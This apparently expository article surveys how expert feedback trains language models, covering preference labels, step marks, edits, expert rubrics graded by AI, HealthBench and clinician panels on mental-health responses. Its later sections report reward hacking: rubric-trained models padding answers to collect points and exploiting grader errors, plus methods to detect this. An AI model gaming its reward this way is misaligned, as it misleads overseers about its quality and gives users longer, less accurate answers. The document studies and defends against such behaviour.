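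Developers can correct for random errors if they know the error rate. In the example, (0.66 − 0.3) / (1 − 2 × 0.3) recovers the original 90%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation that applies the same correction to the training penalty. At a 30% error rate, it multiplies the penalty for the recorded choice by 1.75 and subtracts 0.75 times the penalty for the opposite choice. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the correction divides by zero. The correction also assumes the same error rate for every pair, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts.

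Experiments broadly support the arithmetic. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public dataset after swapping some of the choices. Randomly swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap in a small model, while a larger one needed 33%. The usual accuracy test barely detected the damage, since swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, but reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. If the pairs that need a pharmacist tend to be close ones, non-experts' errors on them will do more harm than their number suggests.

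An error that raters share does little harm when it affects all answers alike. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a uniform shift in how raters used the scale hardly changed the reward model. Shared errors do harm when they depend on some feature of the answers, such as length. The English reward model from HelpSteer3-Preference scored a concise correct answer above a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. Longer answers may often have been better in the training data, but the model sometimes preferred them even when they were wrong.

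### Marks on each step

A reader who finds a long solution wrong has usually found where it goes wrong. Marking individual steps records that location, which a single verdict on the whole solution leaves out. OpenAI's PRM800K is the classic dataset of step marks. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The training set has about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. For nearly all of these solutions, labellers stopped at the first wrong step.

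To qualify for the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 gold problems, and they were given more gold problems as they worked. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. The researchers mostly showed them convincing wrong solutions, meaning ones that the current reward model scored highly. In a simulation with a large reward model in place of the labellers, each label on solutions chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones.

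The algorithm receives a target for each step and learns to predict the probability that the step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives the score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, which drops to 8% if one of the steps falls to 10%. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution, or finding none, can provide about three and a half bits of information, compared with at most one for a right-or-wrong verdict. Where no answer key exists, marking the first error takes the labeller little extra time, because she already has to find a mistake before she can call the solution wrong.

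Lightman and colleagues tested their reward model, which was trained on marks for each step of a solution, by using it to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. Its choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct. The two models had different training data, but step marks also gave better results in a smaller experiment with matched data. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found similar error rates for both methods on primary-school mathematics. Lightman's team attributed the difference between the two studies' findings to its own much larger number of marks.

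Marking steps by hand is expensive, so researchers moved to automatic estimates, as *MM-PRM* (2025) describes. A program has the model continue many times from a step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. These estimates are fairly accurate; people who checked 450 automatic marks for *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) corrected 46. However, the method works only where a program can check the final answer. A model can also learn to exploit weaknesses in a trained step scorer, so *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the scorer with a program that checks each step directly.

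Outside mathematics, it is often unclear what makes a step correct. In *PRO-Step* (2026), one AI model marked the steps of another that searches for information, and a stronger model then marked the same steps. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.82 on final answers, 0.52 on searches and 0.12 on reasoning steps, which were marked on whether they added useful new information. Human experts might do better, but they would face the same difficulty with a clinician's reasoning, since she may be right to consider a diagnosis that she later rejects. Stopping at the first error also suits a proof better than a treatment plan, because if the dose on line two is wrong, the advice on line five still has to be judged separately.

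### Edits to a model's draft

Experts can correct a model's mistakes as well as mark them. In *ToolComp* (2025), annotators marked each step a model took while using software tools and rewrote the incorrect steps before the model continued. Experts can edit ordinary prose in the same way. A pharmacist who adds the warning to answer A keeps the good parts and shows exactly what was missing.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that one edit gives an algorithm three signals. The edited text can serve as a demonstration, the pair of texts as a comparison in which the edited version is preferred, and the amount of editing as a measure of how bad the draft was. Each can mislead. If the expert fixed only the worst fault, a model trained to imitate the edited text also learns the faults she left in, though the comparison remains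 valid. The amount of editing is a crude measure because adding the word "not" barely changes the text but may reverse the advice.

The most detailed study of expert editing concerns prose style. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) paid 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs written by three AI models. The writers made 8,035 edits, put each into one of seven categories, such as cliché or purple prose, and scored every paragraph before and after editing. They earned $100 for each batch of 25 paragraphs, which typically took three hours, or about eight paragraphs and 60 edits an hour.

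Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the other two made about six. Even when they picked the same phrase, one might rewrite it because it seemed a cliché, while another might delete it as unnecessary. The fact that a writer left a sentence unedited is therefore weak evidence that the sentence is good.

A second study, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), trained reward models on 1,000 paragraphs from an extended version of this collection, treating each edited version as better than its draft. The best model agreed with human judgements on 74.3% of a writing benchmark, against 40.9% for GPT-4o and 64.3% for OpenAI's o3. This overall score somewhat overstates how well the model judges writing. It was right 99.8% of the time on a part of the benchmark that compared AI text with human text, but 67.3% of the time when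 both passages were by people, and 51% on choices made by crowd workers. An AI detector with no training in literary quality scored 65% overall. Every edited paragraph contains some human writing, so the reward model may have learned partly to recognise human writing.

A test with nine professional writers is better evidence. A model trained on the edits produced 20 revisions of each of 100 AI drafts, and the reward model scored them. The writers then ranked the highest-scoring revision against the draft and a randomly chosen revision. The highest-scoring revision came first most often, with an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's scores 66% of the time, and 72% when the scores differed by more than one point out of ten. Chakrabarty and colleagues still judge the results to be nowhere near expert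 quality.

Edits also cause problems in training because they change so little of the original answer. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset of 14,461 edited answers collected by NVIDIA. One group of annotators criticised each answer and another revised it. Some early editors ignored the criticism and made their own changes, often cutting text because that is easier than writing it. A model trained to imitate the good edits often returned the draft unchanged, since most words in an edited answer match the draft and copying it gets most tokens right. The researchers therefore built pairs that ranked a good edit above either a bad edit or an exact copy of the draft.

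Training on comparisons is difficult when the texts are nearly identical. Standard direct preference optimisation sometimes failed completely on CH-Wang's small rewrites, and the team got its best results with a variant designed for pairs that differ by only a few words.

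## Rubrics written by experts and applied by AI graders

A pharmacist who compares, marks or edits answers has to read each one. She can instead write a rubric in advance, listing what a good reply to the warfarin question must and must not contain. An AI grader then applies the rubric to each reply the model produces in training.

*Autorubric* (2026) shows how much expert time this can save. Its small training run used about 320 prompts with around seven expert-written criteria each, and the AI grader scored some 12,800 answers, or 40 per prompt, for about $12. CH-Wang's annotators, by comparison, judged about nine pairs of long answers an hour. If an expert takes an hour to write a rubric, an AI grader can use it to score thousands of answers over repeated training runs, at about a dollar per thousand.

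One rubric can also cover many questions. At the investment company Vanguard, experts graded about 100 search queries that a model had rewritten, and explained why some found better documents than others. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria and checked it against expert grades they had set aside. They used the rubric to train a model on 79,000 questions, with eight rewrites of each. Combined with an automatic measure of search quality, the rubric improved retrieval by up to 6% over an all-or-nothing reward. But the questions came from a public collection on general topics, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of financial expertise.

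### How experts write and check a rubric

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Surge AI. An expert first drafts a task and a reference answer. The company then tries the task on a strong model and adjusts the difficulty, because nothing can be learned from a task that every model passes or every model fails.

The expert then reads several model answers and restates what the user wants and why, which guards against taking the request too literally. For example, if someone asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish, a rubric that rewards beginners' vocabulary lists would train the model to ignore the context.

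The expert then writes between 10 and 40 criteria for each task. The usual advice is to test only one thing per criterion, but Mehta and colleagues warn against splitting them too finely. Suppose a pharmacist gave one point for mentioning paracetamol and another for mentioning its effect on warfarin. An answer that wrongly denies any effect could earn both points. A better criterion is "states that several days of regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect", which also gives the grader the correct fact to look for.

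The expert weights the criteria by importance. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) assigns five points to critical criteria, three to major ones and one to minor ones.

A second expert reviews the rubric, and at Surge AI a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. For *RubricBench*, a test of rubric-based judging, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two people write criteria independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria the two writers agreed on. That removes personal preferences, but it can also remove a warning that only one of them knew to include.

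The last step is to check the AI grader. Surge AI's expert grades a reference answer by hand and compares the result with the grader's. She then edits the answer so that it deserves a different verdict, and checks that the grader's verdict changes. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration. The expert fixed this by defining the kind of alliteration she meant.

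### From points to a training reward

The usual formula, which Tkachenko and colleagues also use, is

score = points earned / maximum positive points

Suppose the pharmacist writes three positive criteria and one penalty for the warfarin question. Answers A and B come from the earlier example. A new answer, C, gets the drug interactions right but tells the patient to skip warfarin while taking painkillers.

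| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises against ibuprofen | +10 | yes | yes | yes |
| States that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect | +5 | no | yes | yes |
| Tells the patient to inform the clinic | +5 | no | yes | no |
| Tells the patient to skip warfarin | −8 | no | no | yes |
| Score | | 10/20 = 0.50 | 20/20 = 1.00 | 7/20 = 0.35 |

C meets more of the positive criteria than A but scores lower, because its advice is dangerous. The penalty doesn't count towards the maximum, so an answer that only told the patient to skip warfarin would score −0.40.

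Many developers turn these scores into training with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each score r with the others in the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

The three answers score about 0.62 on average, so training makes B more likely and the other two less likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which also awards points for avoiding a penalty and divides by the total of all points, positive and negative. An empty answer would then score 8/28, or 0.29, instead of zero. This makes no difference for GRPO, because rescaling every score in the group in the same way leaves the advantages unchanged.

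If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This is common with all-or-nothing rewards. Bansal and colleagues calculate that when a model has a one-in-ten chance of success, there is a 43% chance that all eight answers in a group will fail. Partial credit can still distinguish a near miss from a useless answer. In their experiment, rewards differed within 44% of groups under the combined measure, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail one.

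### HealthBench

The best-known expert rubrics come from HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025 to evaluate models rather than train them. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The benchmark has 5,000 realistic conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, each with its own rubric. According to the National Law Review's *HealthBench*, there are 48,562 different criteria, about ten per conversation, across seven themes that include emergency referrals, global health and asking for missing context. Each criterion also belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and following instructions.

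OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that when grading, the model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

An AI grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other meets a fairly low standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two, judged whether an answer met a criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two people giving random verdicts in that proportion would disagree only about 35% of the time. A grader that performs like another physician is therefore useful over thousands of answers, but its verdict on a single criterion is weak evidence.

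Scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to a chart OpenAI published for GPT-5. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored zero and GPT-5 scored 46.2%. But average scores can hide dangerous failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models' worst-case performance was a third lower, and that they were still unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

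In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, for clinicians' consultations, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians settled each rubric over three phases, according to Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026). In about a third of the examples, physicians deliberately looked for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

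Physicians from the matching specialty also wrote answers, with unlimited time and web access. Their answers scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own products on it. The scoring may also favour the models, because a physician who writes a short reply to a colleague loses points for leaving out what seemed too obvious to mention.

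By June 2026 physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model answers for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the physicians' feedback becomes rubrics, which researchers use to evaluate the company's models.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) went further by training on rubric scores. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to answer them. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

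In the simplest baseline, the grader marked each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In a second, it compared the answer with a reference answer before marking it. In a third, it used the same general criteria, such as being concise and correct, for every question. The best rubric method's relative gains over the simplest baseline were 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It did slightly better than marking against a reference answer. The fixed list of criteria did poorly because it missed what mattered in each question.

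The highest-scoring method showed the grader the whole rubric and had it choose a single mark, rather than adding up points. The details of the rubric mattered less than one might expect. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

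However, AI models, not experts, wrote the rubrics in the main experiment, using reference answers. One published science rubric shows the risk. The question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, which is probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric gives four points for explaining how immulcifiers work, whereas a chemist would more likely have corrected the question.

### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

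Gunjal and colleagues did test physicians' rubrics in a smaller experiment. They trained the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
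| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on the physicians' rubrics gave better results than training on rubrics a model wrote from the question alone, but results 1.1 points worse than training on rubrics the model wrote with a reference answer in view. That gap is too small to show that the model's rubrics were better. But physicians also wrote the test's rubrics, which should have favoured training on physicians' rubrics if it had any effect. On this evidence, paying physicians to write 3,500 rubrics brought no clear benefit when good reference answers were available.

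*RubricBench* found a much larger difference, but in judging answers rather than in training. Zhang and colleagues chose 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse one is longer or better formatted. They had each AI judge choose the better answer with its own rubric and then with a human one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 58.0% of the time with its own rubric and 85.3% with the human one. Across the seven models tested, the human rubric raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points.

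Using more computing power to generate rubrics didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when the researchers raised the number of generated rubrics from 4 to 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per question. The five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched no human one.

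These results conflict less than they seem to. The models in *RubricBench* wrote their criteria from the question alone, and rubrics written that way were also worse than the physicians' in Gunjal's experiment. A reference answer supplies much of what these rubrics miss. A model given a good answer to the warfarin question can turn the answer's warning about paracetamol into a criterion, even if it would not have produced the warning on its own. If an expert wrote the reference answer, the model's criteria still draw on her knowledge, and this costs less than having her write the criteria herself.

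In the newest training study, Mehta and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 900 of Surge AI's expert-written tasks, mostly business writing and scheduling. The share of criteria it met on held-out tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the level of a model some 60 times larger without this training. It also improved on two tests by other groups, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, so the improvement wasn't limited to one grader. But this was a single run, and the team didn't train another model on the same tasks with model-written rubrics. The results show that rubric training works, but not how much of the improvement came from the experts.

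Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI report progress on writing rubrics without experts. Training on their model-written rubrics gave a HealthBench score 4.5% higher than training on rubrics from the strongest competing method. That method also used a model to write its rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show that theirs can match physicians at writing rubrics.

### What experts leave unsaid

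A grader can only apply the criteria on the list, and much of what experts know seems to them too obvious to write down. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a walking tour for elderly visitors, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. In another case, a user wanted Java code that would convert every SQL database query into the form used by MongoDB, a different kind of database. Nobody can do that in full, so the human-written rubric required the answer to say so. The model-written rubric instead required particular software libraries, which led the grader to accept code falsely presented as handling every case and to reject an honest, partial solution.

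Human graders can fill such gaps from their own knowledge. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI in global health, attributes the difference between human and AI graders using the same rubric mainly to clinical knowledge of the local context. It suggests giving the AI grader Rwandan clinical guidelines and worked examples. AI graders have much less trouble with explicit criteria. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, two AI models and a human rater closely agreed on whether a doctor had asked particular questions, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.84 to 0.89. They agreed less on the doctor's diagnostic reasoning and treatment plan.

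Developers have tried several ways to identify the unstated criteria. Vanguard's experts explained why one result was better than another, which is often easier than listing requirements in the abstract. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds existing rubrics for similar questions and shows them to the model that writes the new one. This brought its rubrics closer to human ones than examples alone did.

Tkachenko and colleagues have a model write an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric, then have a second model, which hasn't seen the rubric, list what the answer still lacks. A pharmacist could do the same check, since the rubric is missing something if an answer with full marks would still worry her.

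### Padded answers that collect points

Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, classified 12,956 criteria from a large collection of model-written rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that forbid something or check whether claims are true carried 8.6%. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

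A model trained on such rubrics can earn points by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. In one medical experiment, three strong AI judges compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. They were also longer and contained more false claims.

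The judges were AI models, and physicians might have been more or less forgiving. The researchers also didn't test whether rubrics with more penalties would have prevented the decline. Still, the grader had mostly applied the rubric accurately, so the rubric itself is the most likely cause.

An obvious fix is to penalize length. HealthBench Professional's standard score includes a length adjustment, according to the model directory LLM Reference. Another is to make points harder to collect one at a time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) merges 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broader ones, and the grader passes or fails each as a whole. A fluent list of half-relevant facts then earns less, but the algorithm also gets less of the partial credit that makes rubrics useful on hard questions.

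*RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for faults in model-written rubrics before training starts. Its rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 cases across three models and five measures of quality, and the improvement didn't come from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

### Grader errors that training exploits

Even a good rubric fails if the grader misapplies it, because training also reinforces answers that earn points by mistake.

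Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At intervals, they had three leading AI models check the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met. With the weak grader, all three models rejected 39% of these new judgements on medical questions at first and 65% later. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

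The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weaker grader peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while its training reward kept rising. This also casts some doubt on the size of the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers in both training and the final test.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In some, the grader gave the points for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one of them. A criterion that requires both the paracetamol warning and the advice to inform the clinic is prone to this error. In others, the grader credited a claim that the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related but different point. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but far fewer of them.

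Judges can also identify that an answer fails a rubric requirement and still choose it. In one *RubricBench* case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that the second answer didn't provide it, but chose that answer because it explained the problem better.

The most direct fix is to use a stronger grader, though it costs more. Splitting compound criteria and testing whether the verdict changes with the answer, as Surge AI does, should remove some errors before training. Other errors appear only once the model has found them, so researchers also monitor training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 steps, once with the training grader and once with a stronger grader from a different model family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is gaming the training grader.

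In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built known biases into a grader so that they could see when a model starts to exploit one and test whether an AI agent can find that moment in the training logs.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and had it write answers, then compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as training teaches the model what the rubric requires. When it stops shrinking, further training brings little real improvement. In every run, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the strong judges' scores peaked.

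### Rubrics that models outgrow

A rubric that separates good answers from bad ones today may give every answer full marks a year later. At least two physicians validated the criteria in HealthBench's Consensus subset. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on it, and GPT-5's reasoning version scored 95.7%. The criteria still describe good medical answers, but they leave almost no room to measure improvement, and in training the answers being compared would usually tie.

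The usual response is to write harder tasks, as with HealthBench Professional. Surge AI adjusts its tasks based on how current models perform. In June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on only 40.4% of Surge AI's public test tasks. This figure makes the tasks look harder than they are, because missing one criterion counts as failing the whole task. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet all of them only 36% of the time.

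*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) proposes training a model to write better using rubrics that change as the model does. The method takes passages by expert writers and has the current model write its own continuation from the same starting point as each expert. It then learns a rubric that scores the experts' versions as far above the model's as possible. The model trains on that rubric, and the process repeats with its improved writing.

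The experts don't have to explain what makes their writing good, so the rubrics can include criteria they would have left unsaid. But the process ends when it can't find another rubric that separates their writing from the model's, even though an experienced editor might still be able to tell them apart.

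## Specialist panels for sensitive subjects, and what happens when experts disagree

A pharmacist can check a rubric for a warfarin question against published evidence on drug interactions, but a clinician has no comparable evidence for how a chatbot should answer a user who writes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Few clinicians would want the chatbot to confirm the belief, but they may disagree about how bluntly it should contradict the user and how soon it should mention a doctor. For subjects like this, a developer can ask a panel of specialists to help write a standard, then train and test the model against it.

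### How clinicians shaped ChatGPT's responses

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. Over a few months, more than 170 of them wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, analysed or rated the model's responses, or gave general advice.

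OpenAI set out the standard in detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that explain how to recognise a type of sensitive conversation and which responses the company wants and doesn't want. The update covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The guide to emotional reliance separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment that crowds out a person's relationships or obligations. OpenAI mapped the possible harms itself, looked for them in tests and real conversations, and then asked outside experts to review its definitions, so the clinicians corrected and filled in a framework the company had drawn up.

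OpenAI then post-trained the model to follow the guides. In its published example, a frightened user says aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The new model replies that no aircraft or outside force can do this, acknowledges the fear, offers calming exercises, and suggests talking to a friend or a doctor. OpenAI doesn't say which training method it used or how many of the clinicians' ideal responses went into the training data. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier models.

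### Three results and who measured them

| Area | Fall in failing responses in live use (OpenAI's estimate) | Hard tests scored by AI graders, before and after | Fall in undesired responses (clinicians' ratings) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The live-use figures compare the update with the GPT-5 version of 15 August. A response fails if it doesn't fully comply with the taxonomies. The relevant conversations are hard to count because they are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary messages would produce ten false alarms for each real case.

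AI graders produced the second set of results, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Selecting cases this way exaggerates the improvement somewhat, but it probably doesn't fully explain a rise from 27% to 92%. On two older self-harm tests, where the August model had less room to improve, scores rose from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%.

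The first two sets of figures measure how well the model follows OpenAI's written standard. Only the third set relies on clinicians' own verdicts, and it uses a different baseline, the older GPT-4o, so its 39–52% can't be compared with the 65–80%. OpenAI calls these clinicians independent, though it recruited them through its own network. It also reports only relative falls, so a 39% fall could mean that clinicians disliked about 30% of responses instead of 50%, or about 6% instead of 10%. Nobody measured whether users fared better afterwards.

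### Later tests

OpenAI has kept enlarging its panel. It had consulted more than 90 physicians by September 2025, according to *OpenAI’s mental health roadmap* (Becker's Behavioral Health), and was working with more than 260 mental health experts by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). A month later, it published a benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier tests focused on emergencies, while this one also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships.

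Outside tests also suggest that models have improved. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 AI model versions. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. *K-Bench* (2026), which simulates conversations of up to 20 turns, also reports that current models can do very well when risk emerges gradually. Since several developers' models improved, OpenAI's panel can't be the only cause.

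A model can satisfy one panel and still fail another organisation's test. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### What 75% agreement means

OpenAI's clinicians gave the same verdict on a response 71–77% of the time, but some of that agreement is due to chance. If two psychologists each independently approved 70% of responses at random, both would approve 49% of them (0.7 × 0.7) and both would reject 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58%.

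Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two psychologists agree on 75% of responses, kappa is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40. The same 75% would give a kappa of 0.50 if each approved half of the responses, but only 0.22 if each approved 80%. OpenAI hasn't published its clinicians' approval rates, so its figures can't be converted to kappa exactly. If its clinicians each approved 70% of responses, the figures would correspond to a kappa between 0.31 and 0.45. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair".

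Psychiatrists also disagree about patients. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Nordgaard, 2026), 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnosed written cases. Two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters, was 0.48. That is higher than the psychologists' 0.40 despite the lower raw agreement, because random choices among many diagnoses would seldom match.

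### Why clinicians agreed in one study and not in another

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, developed by the mental health company Spring Health. To validate it, Bentley, Belli and colleagues simulated 90 conversations in which AI models played ten users (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026). Three of the company's clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. Their agreement score (alpha) was 0.77, and all three gave the same verdict in about 75% of the 450 cases.

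*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found little agreement between experts. Three psychiatrists marked 360 single answers from four AI models on eight factors, such as correctness and empathy, using five-point scales. Alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, ran from −0.20 to 0.21 for the individual factors. By another measure, only about 27% of the variation in marks reflected real differences between the answers, and the rest came from the raters.

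The rating forms probably explain much of the gap. VERA-MH's clinicians worked through 30 specific items, based on criteria such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists had to judge how much empathy was enough for a score of 4. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) suggests that agreement depends heavily on what experts are asked to rate. Two experts rated the same kind of emotional support for different qualities, and their kappa was 0.80 for soothing the user but 0.40 for endorsement.

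The psychiatrists agreed least about "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer conveys the limits of an AI. Psychiatrist C gave a high mark only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the answers a 2. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A had given a 4.

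VERA-MH's rubric settles this point in advance by rating a chatbot that fails to disclose that it is an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Clinicians who side with A and those who side with C would both have to give that rating. The alpha of 0.77 therefore shows that clinicians can apply a written standard consistently. The low figures from Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists left to interpret broader criteria would not all write the same standard.

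The choice of raters also mattered. VERA-MH's six clinicians worked for one company, trained together, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture may have raised their agreement. Jafari's team deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks, and gave them 90 minutes of joint practice. In interviews afterwards, Psychiatrist A cared most about whether an answer could hurt someone, B about whether the person would go on to seek help, and C about whether the answer suited the person's culture.

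The answers themselves may also have affected how closely raters agreed. VERA-MH's clinicians rated answers of widely varying quality, placing 31% of their ratings in the best category and 24% in the most harmful. When nearly all answers deserve similar marks, small differences between raters can push a chance-corrected measure of agreement close to zero. C's marks on the two harm factors averaged more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room for variation.

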